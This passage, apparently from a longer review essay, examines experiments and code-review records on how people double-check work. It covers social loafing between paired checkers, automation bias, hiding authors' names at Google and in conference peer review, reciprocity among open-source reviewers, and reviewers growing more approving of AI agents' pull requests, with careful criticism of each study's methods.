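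In the second experiment, Cymek formed the pairs only in the analysis, by combining the letters that real first searchers found with those found by second searchers who had never seen the first searchers' marks. The real first searchers found fewer than half of the letters, so a second searcher who saw their work would have had less reason to rely on it and might have tried harder. In some earlier experiments that Cymek reviews, people worked harder to make up for a weak partner.

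Cymek suspects that workload explains why the second checkers loafed so much in the chemical plant and hardly at all with the images. The plant gave people three jobs at once, as did the monitoring experiments, and people with too much to do may cut back first on the task that somebody else also covers. Nobody has yet tested this by running the same task with and without the extra jobs. Conte and Jacobs's participants loafed with only a document to check, so loafing doesn't require a heavy workload. If Cymek is right, though, a second approval should help least when reviewers are busiest.

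In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) asked 198 people, in pairs, to identify misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked collaboratively. Interruptions made no difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that any extra demand on attention makes a double check less accurate. Accuracy was also lower when the task called for critical analysis than when it only called for matching items, and code review is mostly analysis. The experiment supports having two checkers work independently, but because everyone had a partner, it doesn't show how much either arrangement improves on one person.

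### Review time as a measure of care

Most of these experiments measure checking by time or clicks. The circuit-board experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* gives companies a reason to be wary of doing the same, even though review software records times automatically. The partner in that experiment was a robot arm, so its evidence concerns trust in a machine, but the measurement problem is the same when the partner is human.

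The 42 participants, all students, looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in images of 320 circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected, with the defects marked in red. The marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the boards but left out five in the last quarter. People who worked alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people who received the marked boards found 3.3.

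The two groups looked alike on every measure of effort. Both uncovered about nine-tenths of each image, and both sped up from roughly 19 seconds an image to about 11. People in both groups said that they had tried hard, felt responsible and done a good job. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that the people who followed the robot kept up the movements of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered, which they call "looking but not seeing".

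The experiment did not measure attention, so that explanation is a guess. A more ordinary possibility is that the people who followed the robot were out of practice when its marks stopped. For three quarters of the session, they had every defect pointed out to them, while the people working alone practised finding defects for themselves. The result is also statistically fragile, because it seems to have reached the reported significance level of 0.029 in a one-sided test and would miss the usual threshold of 0.05 in a two-sided test. The scores of the people who followed the robot also varied more, so its marks may have badly affected some of them and had no effect on others.

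Even with these doubts, the experiment shows that equal time doesn't guarantee equal detection. In the image search, by contrast, second searchers spent about a fifth less time than first searchers but didn't find significantly fewer letters. A fall in review time is also hard to interpret. Both groups in the circuit-board experiment got much faster, yet the people working alone still found about 80% of the defects overall. A manager who saw only the times might have thought people were becoming habituated when they were getting better at the job.

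Review times can still be used to catch the worst cases. If Ruth approves 600 changed lines eight seconds after opening them, she hasn't read them. But a twenty-minute review doesn't prove that she read every line, since she may have spent the time repeating Marta's explanation to herself or answering email. A company that rewards longer reviews would probably get them, but the behavior of the students who followed the robot suggests that the extra time might make little difference.

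### Groups that discuss an AI's advice

When two reviewers must approve something, they usually decide separately. For a release or a disputed change, they are more likely to talk until they agree, often with an AI's recommendation in front of them. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people, all recruited online. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that American courts have used. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

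Groups followed the algorithm more than individuals did. When the algorithm was right, groups agreed with it 76% of the time and individuals 63%. When it was wrong, groups agreed with it 68% of the time and individuals 53%. The effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out, because the algorithm was right in only 57% of the cases that Chiang and colleagues used. Groups ended up 57.8% accurate and individuals 55.3%, which is not a significant difference.

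This result is more worrying for human review of AI output than for the task in the experiment. If a coding agent is right 95% of the time, people who agree with it more often will make more correct decisions overall, but reviewers are there to catch the other 5%. In this experiment, individuals rejected 47% of the algorithm's wrong predictions, and groups rejected 32%. A review meeting with the same tendency would make mostly correct decisions but miss more of the agent's faults than individual reviewers would.

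The chat logs suggest how discussion can strengthen trust in a machine. Some groups began with the algorithm's prediction and argued about whether it was reasonable. Others used it to support an opinion they already held, or to settle a disagreement. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote. Going with the machine may let two people end an argument without either giving way to the other. Reluctance to object to a colleague could then increase reliance on the AI even when nobody thinks especially well of it. This interpretation is based on a few chat messages, and the experiment didn't test it.

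One advantage of groups was that they were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the algorithm (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). A reviewer who has discussed a suspected fault with a colleague may therefore be more willing to stand by the objection. Chiang and colleagues also found that groups whose members thought differently about the cases relied on the algorithm less but were no more accurate.

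### From students to colleagues

Most participants in the monitoring and inspection experiments were students. Sessions lasted about an hour or two, participants knew they were being studied, and no customer was harmed if they missed something. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek calls the laboratory setting the main limitation of the circuit-board experiment and wants tests with skilled workers in real workplaces. The researchers expect a much greater loss of motivation in longer shifts, where tasks are routine and people get little feedback. That is plausible, but professionals also have reputations to protect and skills that students lack, which could reduce the loss. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA study in which two-person crews of pilots also showed automation bias. That study had no pilots working alone, so it doesn't show whether a partner helped.

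The tasks were also simpler than reading code. Skitka's students could catch a wrong directive by glancing at a gauge that was always right. Ruth has no such gauge, so to find out whether the agent's fix to the billing software charges customers twice, she has to work out what the code does. That takes more effort and gives her a better reason to leave the job to Jonas. But according to Cymek, people tend to loaf less on difficult tasks because they feel that their own contribution is needed. The effects may therefore be larger or smaller in code review. The 25% loss comes from one monitoring task and shouldn't serve as an estimate for code review.

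The finding that people check less when they believe somebody else is checking too probably does carry over, at least to reviewers who are busy and whose own contribution nobody will assess. The researchers found this more than once among strangers who sat behind partitions and knew almost nothing about each other. The effect doesn't require friendship, loyalty or a debt, so a company can't prevent it just by choosing reviewers who have never met.

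These experiments hardly test whether friendship between reviewers makes checking worse. Participants checked the output of a machine or an anonymous set of images, so they had no colleague to disappoint, no favours to return and no reason to expect to work with the same partner the next week. Long acquaintance might help, because a reviewer would know from experience when a colleague can be relied on, as Conte and Jacobs's participants seemed to know after a few documents. It might also stop the reviewer from checking often enough to notice when the colleague's work gets worse. Testing this would mean giving the same planted faults to pairs who have worked together for years and to pairs who have just met.

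## Experiments on knowing who wrote the work

If Ruth relies on Marta's reputation, hiding Marta's name should change how Ruth reads the code. Researchers have hidden authors' names on code at Google and on papers at academic conferences. Others have kept the name and changed what reviewers were told about the author. These experiments concern trust between people, not trust in AI, because the reviewers believed a person had written the work.

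### Hiding names at Google

In early 2019, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues built a browser extension that removed the author's name from Google's review tool and the emails it sends (*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*). They randomly assigned 439 volunteers either to use the extension for about two weeks or to a control group that reviewed as usual. Of these volunteers, 300 reported on 5,217 reviews with the name hidden, and 95 in the control group reported on 1,935 reviews.

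After approving a change, engineers with the extension said how certain they were of the author's identity and, unless they were uncertain, named the person. In ordinary reviews they named the right person 77% of the time and the wrong one 2% of the time. They pressed the extension's button to reveal the name in fewer than 1% of reviews. Mostly they recognised the author from the part of the code that had changed or the kind of change. In about a quarter of reviews, they knew because they had been in touch with the author, usually after the author contacted them.

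The results were very different for readability reviews. Google requires changes to follow its recommended practices for each programming language, such as those for naming and testing. If the author isn't certified in the language, a certified reviewer has to approve the change. Google draws this reviewer at random from a queue, which holds hundreds of people for popular languages. These reviewers correctly named the author in only 24 of 526 reviews, or about 5%, and in a third of those 24, the author had contacted them.

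The extension hid the name in both kinds of review, so the difference must come from who the reviewers were. Most changes at Google go to somebody on the author's team, who already knows who is working on what. A reviewer picked at random from a large queue usually doesn't know this. If Ruth has heard Marta talk about the billing fault all week, she will know the fix is Marta's even with the name hidden. Having an agent write the code would make little difference, since the fault and the files would still point to Marta.

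Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not randomly assign changes to the two kinds of review, and readability reviewers had a narrower job, which may have given them less reason to wonder about the author. Reviewers who said they were uncertain never had to guess, so some may have had a good hunch. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap between 77% and 5%. A more practical limit is that random assignment needs a large pool of reviewers. In a company with six engineers, a randomly chosen reviewer would nearly always know Marta.

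Choosing reviewers at random can also weaken reciprocity and make it easier to object, even if the author's name stays visible. A reviewer drawn from hundreds probably owes Marta nothing and may never need a favour from her. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat used random assignment for a similar purpose. But a stranger may not know the code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite research at Microsoft in which reviewers gave more useful comments if they had worked with the code before, but being on the author's team made no difference. This suggests drawing at random from people outside the team who know the code, if the company has enough of them.

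### What the Google experiment could not detect

Hiding names had no clear effect on speed or quality. Typical review time rose from 3.5 to 4.4 minutes in the group with hidden names, and from 4.1 to 4.5 minutes in the control group. After adjusting for the size of the change being reviewed and other differences, the researchers found no significant difference. By their description, however, the model compares the groups' overall review times, not how much each group slowed down. Both groups sped up again after the experiment.

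The researchers measured quality by counting rollbacks, where a team undoes a change it has already accepted. Changes that engineers approved with the name hidden were no more or less likely to be rolled back than changes the same engineers approved before or after the experiment. The paper gives the follow-up period as 10 months in one place and roughly 17 in another. In the control group, the odds of a rollback rose by 1% or 2% during the experiment. Rollbacks are a crude measure of review, because a team can fix a fault without undoing the change, and many faults go unnoticed.

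The experiment would have hidden a real effect partly because most reviewers knew the author anyway. If reviewers spent 20% longer on a change when they really didn't know who wrote it, the average review time would rise by less than 5%, because at most 23% of ordinary reviews met that condition. The researchers could not simply compare reviews in which people knew the author with those in which they didn't, because the two groups of reviews covered different changes.

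The control group also may not have reviewed as usual. Its members knew that the experiment was about hiding names, and after each approval they answered a question about how knowing the author had affected the review. For readability changes, 17% of authors reviewed by the control group felt they had been treated more fairly than they expected, compared with 7% of authors whose names were hidden. Murphy-Hill and colleagues then surveyed authors whose reviewers had not taken part in the experiment, and the figure was 10%. The control group therefore seems to have reviewed more fairly than usual, which would make hiding names look less useful than it is.

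The experiment also did not test whether hiding names reduced bias, which was the original reason for hiding them. That would have required comparing how different groups of authors fared with and without their names, which the researchers thought would probably take a larger experiment. Engineers filed their reports only after approving a change, so the reports can't show whether hiding names led to more refusals. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that even a reviewer who is 95% sure who the author is might behave differently because of the remaining doubt, but they did not test this.

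The engineers' written comments afterwards are more suggestive. Of 198 who described the main benefit of hidden names, 36% saw none and 33% said they had reviewed more thoroughly because they couldn't rely on knowing who the author was. One described social trust in the sense used here, admitting to approving changes more readily for people they trusted, "even if I don't fully understand the content of the change". In the control group, engineers thought that knowing the author had sped up 26% of their reviews. They may have saved that time by skipping inspection or by knowing what the change was for. Of 233 engineers who named the main drawback of hidden names, nearly half complained of missing context, such as the reason for a change or its urgency.

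### Labels on identical code

Experimenters can also invent an author instead of hiding the real one. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave 37 students six proposed fixes to a Java program that draws charts. A bug report named the author as either J. Miller, a senior developer paid $100 an hour, or M. Smith, a developer paid $40 an hour, and marked the fix as high or low priority. The students had ten minutes to accept or reject each fix while a device tracked their eyes. The code was the same under every label, so any consistent difference would come from the labels.

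| | Senior author | Junior author | High priority | Low priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 54% | 57% | 56% | 50% |
| Judged correctly | 68% | 65% | 70% | 63% |
| Seconds per fix | 429 | 420 | 449 | 406 |

Only the difference in time between high and low priority was statistically significant. Students also rated the overall quality of high-priority fixes higher. The author's seniority had no significant effect on ratings, but students spent more of their attention on the relevant parts of the program when the author was supposedly senior. They mostly denied that either label had swayed them, and about 60% said the author's experience made no difference to whether they accepted a fix.

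These results deserve less weight than the careful design suggests, because the paper contradicts itself about what the students did. Its methods section first describes a different experiment, in which each participant fixed two bugs with help from either a colleague or GitHub Copilot, and a figure caption describes that experiment too. The paper also names two different eye trackers and says that an average of 26 lines were repaired in fixes that averaged only 11 lines, which is impossible. The procedure, the survey and the main results all fit the experiment with labels, so the conflicting details are probably left over from other work, but the reported numbers may contain similar mistakes.

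The statistics are also weak. Yabesi and colleagues tested six measures of performance for each label and found two significant results, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04. With twelve tests, chance alone would produce a result that strong in about half of such experiments. The lack of an effect on decisions doesn't prove much either, because with 222 reviews in all, the results are compatible with a senior author's acceptance rate being anywhere from about 16 percentage points lower than a junior author's to about 10 points higher.

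A job title and an hourly rate are also a poor substitute for knowing the author. The students had never worked with J. Miller, and rejecting the fix would not have upset anyone. Reviewers who know an author can draw on that person's record, which is what the Rust developers meant when they said that reputation affected how carefully they reviewed. The experiment tested whether a cue about competence changes a review, but it did not test the effects of reciprocity or the social discomfort of objecting.

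### Seeing an earlier reviewer's comment

Ruth also sees Jonas's comments, which might alert her to a kind of fault she hadn't considered, or might narrow her search to that kind and make her miss others. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this with 85 people, most of them professional programmers. Each person reviewed one of two code changes, each with three faults, two of the same type and one of another. Some people, chosen at random, saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two matching faults. The researchers recorded who found the other two faults.

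The comment on the first change was about a missing value that would crash the program. Programmers often don't check for this in a review because they expect another part of the program to prevent it. The comment on the second change was about an unusual case that the code handled wrongly, which reviewers normally look for.

| Fault still to find | Found by people who saw the comment | Found by people who saw no comment |
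|---|---|---|
| First change, same type as the comment | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| First change, different type | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Second change, same type as the comment | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Second change, different type | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment made a large difference only when it was about the fault that reviewers tend to forget. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments serve as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other faults, so their results give no reason to hide comments until everyone has finished. The reminder effect is well supported, but the absence of distraction is less certain. Across both changes, 63% of the people who saw a comment found the fault of a different type, compared with 71% of those who didn't see one. That gap could easily be chance, but with so few people the true loss could be anywhere from nothing to well over 20 percentage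 points. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would only have confirmed a trivial effect, but their sample is too small to establish that.

The result also applies only to reviewers who are trying to find faults. Spadini and colleagues asked participants to find as many as possible and excluded anyone who skipped or skimmed the code. That makes sense in a study of attention, but it removes the people most likely to leave the work to Jonas. Participants also saw a criticism, which, unlike a bare approval, gave them something to check. In Cymek's image search, a partner's silence seemed to make people hesitant to add marks. Spadini's experiment therefore supports showing Ruth what Jonas found, but leaves open whether she should see that he approved.

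Participants knew nothing about the earlier reviewer, so the experiment can't show whether a trusted colleague's comment has more influence than a stranger's. It also didn't test comments from an AI reviewer. A programmer who treats an AI's list of faults as complete might stop looking sooner, but that would be automation bias rather than social trust.

### Author names in academic peer review

Academic conferences have also experimented with hiding authors' names. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) compared the two at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and sent each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and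 two who couldn't.

Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to favour papers by famous authors, by authors at top universities and, above all, by authors at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. The odds of a favourable score were 1.63 times as high for a famous author and 2.10 times as high for an author at one of those companies. That would raise a 30% chance of a favourable score to about 41% for a famous author and about 47% for one of the companies. Reviewers wrote about 2,070 characters on average whether or not they saw the names.

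There are two reasons to doubt Tomkins and colleagues' finding that reviewers who saw names favored famous authors. First, reviewers requested the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names requested fewer papers and leaned toward top institutions. They may have liked some papers better because they had chosen them for different reasons. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) raises a second, more technical objection. Tomkins and colleagues measured each paper's quality by the scores of reviewers who saw no names, but two such reviewers often disagreed (their scores had a correlation of 0.38). If famous authors do write better papers, a poor measure of quality misses part of the difference, and the analysis then attributes that part to fame. When there is no bias, this kind of test is supposed to report one no more than 5% of the time, but under plausible conditions it can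 do so at least half the time.

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided the first problem by assigning papers at random. At a neuroscience conference, two reviewers who saw the names and two who didn't scored each of 657 submissions from 1 to 10. Papers submitted by students averaged 5.7 either way, while those submitted by more senior people averaged 6.3 with the names visible and 5.9 without them. So the names didn't directly hurt students but raised established researchers' scores, as social trust would be expected to do. When papers compete for places, this has much the same effect as lowering students' scores. Uchida estimates that hiding names would have cut the gap in acceptance rates from 12 percentage points to 1.

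Senior researchers might deserve a bonus if their work is better than a short summary can show. Uchida checked this by counting citations five years later. Papers that reviewers would have chosen without seeing names were cited about as often as those they would have chosen with names, and the data rule out an average difference of more than about five citations. Seeing the names also did little to make reviewers agree. The correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.26 when both saw the names and 0.23 when neither did. If the same held for code, knowing the author would hardly make two reviewers more likely to miss the same faults. It may not hold, because these reviewers worked separately and their scores measured taste as much as error.

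Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, ran a similar comparison on 530 conference submissions and got more mixed results. Visible names again favoured papers with more senior coauthors, but also papers whose first author was a PhD student. They disadvantaged Asian first authors compared with white ones. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, partly because reviewers' judgements are noisy whether or not they see names. Ratings from the two systems predicted later publication about equally well. The researchers conclude that hiding names doesn't eliminate unfairness, but that showing them doesn't improve judgement enough to justify the risk.

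Academic reviewers identify authors much less often than Google's engineers do. In Uchida's experiment, most guesses by reviewers who saw no names were wrong, though guessing was optional. Software can do better. Tomkins and colleagues cite a program that identified authors 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for those with at least 100 earlier papers. Conference reviewers are more like the reviewers in Google's readability queue than like teammates, since they rarely attend the author's planning meetings.

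Names probably matter more in reviews of conference papers than in reviews of code. Uchida's reviewers saw only a two-page summary and had to judge qualities such as originality, which can't be tested, whereas Ruth can run code to see whether it charges a customer twice. But if she reads only the description of a pull request, she is judging from a summary too, and Marta's name may influence her as much as a famous name influences a conference reviewer.

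Prestige can also make reviewers kinder to flawed work. In an experiment at an orthopaedics journal, 119 people reviewed the same invented manuscript, which contained five subtle mistakes, according to The Scientist's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*. Some reviewers believed that two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons had written it. Tomkins and colleagues report that these reviewers were significantly more favourable. In *Journal editors' perspectives on the communication practices in biomedical journals*, one editor recalled that famous groups used to receive "really short superficial reviews" full of praise, and said that hiding names had solved the problem.

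The conference experiments are better evidence about the effect of an author's reputation than about the effect of knowing the author personally. For personal ties, the best comparison here comes from Swedish medical grants. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* reports that success rates were about 15% higher when applicants had a personal affiliation with members of the committee. Those ties were not assigned at random, so the better-connected applicants may also have been better scientists.

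### How large an effect the code experiments could miss

Knowing who wrote a paper clearly affects its scores in academic review, and probably whether it is accepted. In code review, author labels may change where people look and how long they take, but they seem to leave decisions about the same. The experiments with code don't rule out an effect on decisions, because they were smaller or, at Google, failed to hide the author from most of the people involved.

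The effect on the detection rate matters most to Marta's company. Suppose knowing Marta lowers Ruth's detection rate from 70% to 60%. Ruth might never notice the difference, but she would miss a third more faults. An experiment with a good chance of detecting that drop would need about 350 reviews of a planted fault with the author known and 350 with the author unknown. Yabesi and colleagues had about 111 reviews for each kind of author, all by students who had never met either author.

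## What code review records show about reciprocity, workload and habituation

Code review records cover much of what the experiments leave out, because they come from colleagues who work together for months, owe each other favours and have more changes waiting than they can read. But nobody planted faults in these changes, so researchers have to use counts of approvals, comments and later repairs to judge how carefully people reviewed them.

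### Reviewing for others and getting accepted

If Ruth and Marta were trading approvals, as colleagues in a repeated game might, Ruth's reviewing activity should be linked to her success as an author. In *Quid Pro Quo*, Gavidia-Calderon, Han and Bennaceur (2022) looked for such links in nine open-source projects on GitHub, including Kubernetes and Visual Studio Code. The guide to their code, Team Balloon's *Analysing Reciprocity in Code Review* (2022), describes two monthly counts for each developer: the number of merged pull requests they reviewed and the number they wrote.

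The researchers fitted a vector autoregression to each developer's counts of reviews and accepted changes, which predicts each count from the earlier values of both. Suppose Ruth's past acceptances give a fair forecast of how many of her changes the project will merge in June. If adding how much she reviewed in April and May improves that forecast, her reviewing passes a Granger test. Acceptances can also predict later reviews, and the researchers counted either direction as reciprocity.

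Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues studied 42 active developers, of whom 24 had records that gave a valid model, and found reciprocity in 6 of those 24. Two of the six worked on Kubernetes, two on React, one on Kafka and one on Visual Studio Code. With two tests per developer at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would flag two or three of the 24, and six or more only about one time in forty, so the result is probably not just chance. But a Granger test shows only that one count helps to forecast the other, and a release schedule in which everybody reviews in one month and merges their own work in the next could produce the same pattern.

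None of this shows that anyone went easy on a colleague. The counts measure how much people reviewed and how much of their own work was accepted. A merged pull request counts the same however long Ruth spent reviewing it, and one that she blocked for good doesn't count. The counts also combine all of a person's colleagues, so Ruth could review Marta's changes and have her own accepted by Jonas. To find a bargain between two people, a researcher would have to check whether Ruth treats Marta's changes more gently after Marta has approved hers, and whether those changes later turn out to contain more faults. Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues had a more benign interest in reciprocity, and suggest that projects could use it to recruit reviewers, who are often in short supply.

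### Familiar authors

Acceptance records give a little more evidence about social trust. In *Interpersonal Trust in OSS*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2023) read 100 pull requests from four Apache Software Foundation projects, 75 accepted and 25 rejected. None of the rejected pull requests had a reviewer or commenter from the author's GitHub organisation. Among the accepted ones, shared membership was fairly common, reaching 11 of 19 in one project. Nine of the rejected pull requests came from people who had never had a change accepted by the project they submitted to.

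A reviewer with no social trust might still accept more work from people in the same organisation. These colleagues know its rules, talk before anyone writes code and probably write better changes for that project than a newcomer does.

The same difficulty affects the most striking number in the study. In 79 of the 100 pull requests, the person who closed the request or at least one reviewer had accepted every pull request they had ever closed in the project. One developer had closed 272 and accepted them all. Closing an accepted pull request is the last step of a review, so this developer may simply have merged work after others had finished discussing it, rather than approving everything without scrutiny. Another reviewer had accepted only 10 of 99, perhaps because their job was to close abandoned proposals. Sajadi and colleagues interpret such records as a sign of how readily a person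 trusts others, but the records could just as well reflect how a project divides its work.

Their sample shows a possible sign of social loafing. When an author asked several people for a review, it was uncommon for others to respond after the first had. The researchers point out that people get a lot of requests and that a project may need only one approval, in which case those who didn't respond were saving time rather than shirking.

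Commercial records let researchers compare teammates with outsiders as reviewers. *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development* (Witter dos Santos and Nunes, 2018) cites research at one organisation in which members of the code author's team wrote 75% of review feedback, and their comments were slightly less useful than those from other teams. The difference can't be large, since Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite research at Microsoft in which belonging to the author's team made no difference. In Witter dos Santos and Nunes's own data, from 201 developers at an unnamed company, each reviewer commented most per line when two teams were involved. That could mean that teammates let things pass, or that outsiders have to ask about things teammates already know.

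Reputation has a clearer effect on review speed. *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) cites research in which well-regarded open-source developers got faster feedback and were more likely to have their changes accepted. Its survey of earlier work doesn't show whether they deserved this treatment.

According to Witter dos Santos and Nunes, an earlier study found that reviewers were less rigorous, and found fewer defects, in files that had often been faulty before. They concentrated on superficial matters such as coding standards. If reviewers had based their trust on each file's record, they would have checked these files more carefully. The most likely reason is that some files are hard to understand, so authors make mistakes in them and reviewers check only what they can judge. If so, a file's past faults are as much a sign that its reviewer needs help as a reason for suspicion.

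### More reviewers and larger changes

Bavota and Russo, in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (2015), compared how often reviewed and unreviewed changes introduced bugs in three open-source projects. They traced the lines repaired in each bug fix back to the change that had last touched them and counted that change as the source of the bug. In the office suite LibreOffice, 2.8% of reviewed changes had introduced a bug, compared with 5.6% of unreviewed ones. The gap seems to be wider in Android, but the paper's text and table give different figures for it.

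In LibreOffice, reviewed changes that introduced a bug had 1.08 reviewers on average, and those that didn't had 1.28. So at most 8% of the faulty changes had more than one reviewer, while up to 28% of the clean ones did. Scilab, a program for numerical computing, showed almost the same difference. Android showed none, but its changes had about four reviewers each. This pattern is consistent with a second reviewer helping and a fifth adding little. However, the projects did not assign reviewers at random, so changes with two reviewers may differ in other ways from changes with one. The number of comments had no clear link to later bugs in any of the three projects, which matters when comments are used as a measure of care.

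Witter dos Santos and Nunes studied 8,329 reviews from 72 weeks of work on an operating system for network equipment. Here, too, people were reviewing other people's work. They found that larger changes got less attention in several ways. A smaller proportion of the invited reviewers took part, especially above 600 lines. Changes of 601 to 800 lines took only about twice as long to approve as changes a tenth of that size, and comments per 100 lines fell steeply as changes grew.

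That last result is partly due to how comments were measured. The researchers counted a vote as a comment, so a single approving vote counts as 10 comments per 100 lines on a 10-line change, but only 0.1 comments per 100 lines on a 1,000-line change. A reviewer who read both changes with equal care and found no problems would seem to have neglected the larger one. The fall in participation is better evidence because this way of counting can't explain it.

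Advice on code review often limits how many lines to read per hour and how many hours to review per day. Witter dos Santos and Nunes cite Kemerer and Paulk (2009) and Ferreira and colleagues (2010) for these limits, and explain that tired reviewers make errors. The limits are best treated as history because they predate coding agents by more than a decade and later records can't confirm them. Review software logs the days between upload and approval, not the hours anyone spent reading. The records also don't show a single safe size for a change. Comment density fell from the smallest changes onwards and levelled off at around 600 lines, without a sudden drop at any size.

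There is less direct evidence on workload. *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* cites a study in which a reviewer's load significantly affected review outcomes. One plausible explanation is that people with many open reviews ignore new invitations, a hypothesis proposed in *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018).

Something similar happens to agents' work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study of rejected pull requests from AI agents. Most failed because reviewers abandoned them, because they duplicated other work or because the build or tests failed. Larger changes were less likely to be merged. Abandoning a change spares the reviewer from having to read it or object to it, and keeps out any good work along with the faults. An overloaded open-source reviewer can do this to a stranger's agent, but Ruth can hardly do it to Marta,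 a colleague she will see the next morning.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI agents

The records most directly about AI output come from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether people become more lenient as they review more code from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. This concerns trust in the AI rather than trust between colleagues, though a reviewer may have known the person who set the agent to work.

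Yu and colleagues used a public collection of AI agents' pull requests to popular GitHub projects and selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. These people submitted 11,429 reviews in about seven months of 2025, each ending in an approval, a request for changes or a comment without a verdict. The researchers split each person's reviews by date into an early half and a late half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of early reviews to 36.8% of late ones. The researchers also divided the reviews into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

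| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rise of 14.5 percentage points in the table and the rise of 6.7 points between halves describe the same trend. The first is larger because it compares the two ends of the trend, while the second compares the averages of its two halves. Even in the last tenth, fewer than half of reviews were approvals.

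About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change. The typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so a single different verdict would move the approval rate in one half of those reviews by about 12 points. Much of the movement must be noise, but noise alone should have moved about as many reviewers down as up.

To see whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of people's pull requests in the same projects. The approval rate for code written by agents rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. For code written by people, it fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June and 22.2% in July, though the July figure is based on only 207 reviews.

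This comparison is weaker than the one within reviewers. Only 728 of the 1,851 people who reviewed human work also reviewed agents, and only 26 had enough reviews of agents in both periods to be compared with themselves. The mix of human pull requests may also have changed. If experienced developers were handing more of their routine work to agents, the code that people still wrote would have included a larger share of difficult changes and newcomers' contributions, which could explain a falling approval rate.

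### Trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals: reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, they may have had too much work and approved changes with little scrutiny, or they may have become habituated. The researchers favour a mixture of habituation and growing workload, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose a lot wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose rate hardly changed wrote about as many as before.

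But approvals and comments partly measure the same thing, because people approve a change when they have little left to say about it and leave a review without a verdict in order to comment. Suppose approvals never carried inline comments and every other review carried the same number throughout. Then the rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would by itself cut the average from 1.01 comments per review to about 0.81, close to the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues found. This overstates the effect, since some approvals do carry comments, but a large part of the 22% fall may still reflect the rise in approvals and so add no new evidence.

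The approval rate has a similar problem, because it counts reviews rather than pull requests. If a reviewer eventually approves every change, a third of her reviews are approvals when she comments twice before approving, and half are when she comments only once. If her average fell from 3.3 reviews per approval in the early period to 2.7 in the late one, her approval rate would rise by almost exactly the published amount without her approving any more changes. She might need fewer rounds because she had become careless or because the agent got the changes right sooner.

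The agents may well have improved. All four that Yu and colleagues analysed separately received updates in 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. They argue that improvement is not the full explanation because approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar. That is hard to establish for someone with 17 reviews, since the person's experience grows as the year passes. Pull requests stayed about the same size, so the work did not become easier by getting smaller, but it could have become easier in other ways.

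The code could also improve in step with the reviewer's experience. In many projects, the person who reviews an agent's code is the one who asked for it. After thirty requests, that person knows which tasks the agent can manage and how to describe them, so their later requests can get better code than their first, even if the agent hasn't changed. The extra trust would then be warranted, and the records would look the same as they do now.

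A sensible reviewer reads less once faults become rarer, though Yu and colleagues expected warranted trust to leave the depth of inspection unchanged. Less inspection could therefore reflect good judgement, exhaustion or habit. These explanations can be told apart by whether the reviewer responds to bad news, as with Ruth's trust in Marta. A researcher could test this with the same records by checking whether people who had just rejected an agent's change were stricter about its next few.

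The evidence for the workload explanation is that the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues infer that changes spent longer in the queue and that people spent less time on each. The first inference is reasonable, but they had no record of when reviewers started reading, so they could not measure how long reviews took. If a reviewer starts reading one change after lunch and approves it at two, but leaves another until morning and approves it after a two-minute skim, the records distinguish the two only by how long they waited. A later round of comments on the same pull request would also count as a long wait. If backlog was pushing people to approve, approvals should have been more common after longer waits, but the correlation was only 0.08, which could easily be chance.

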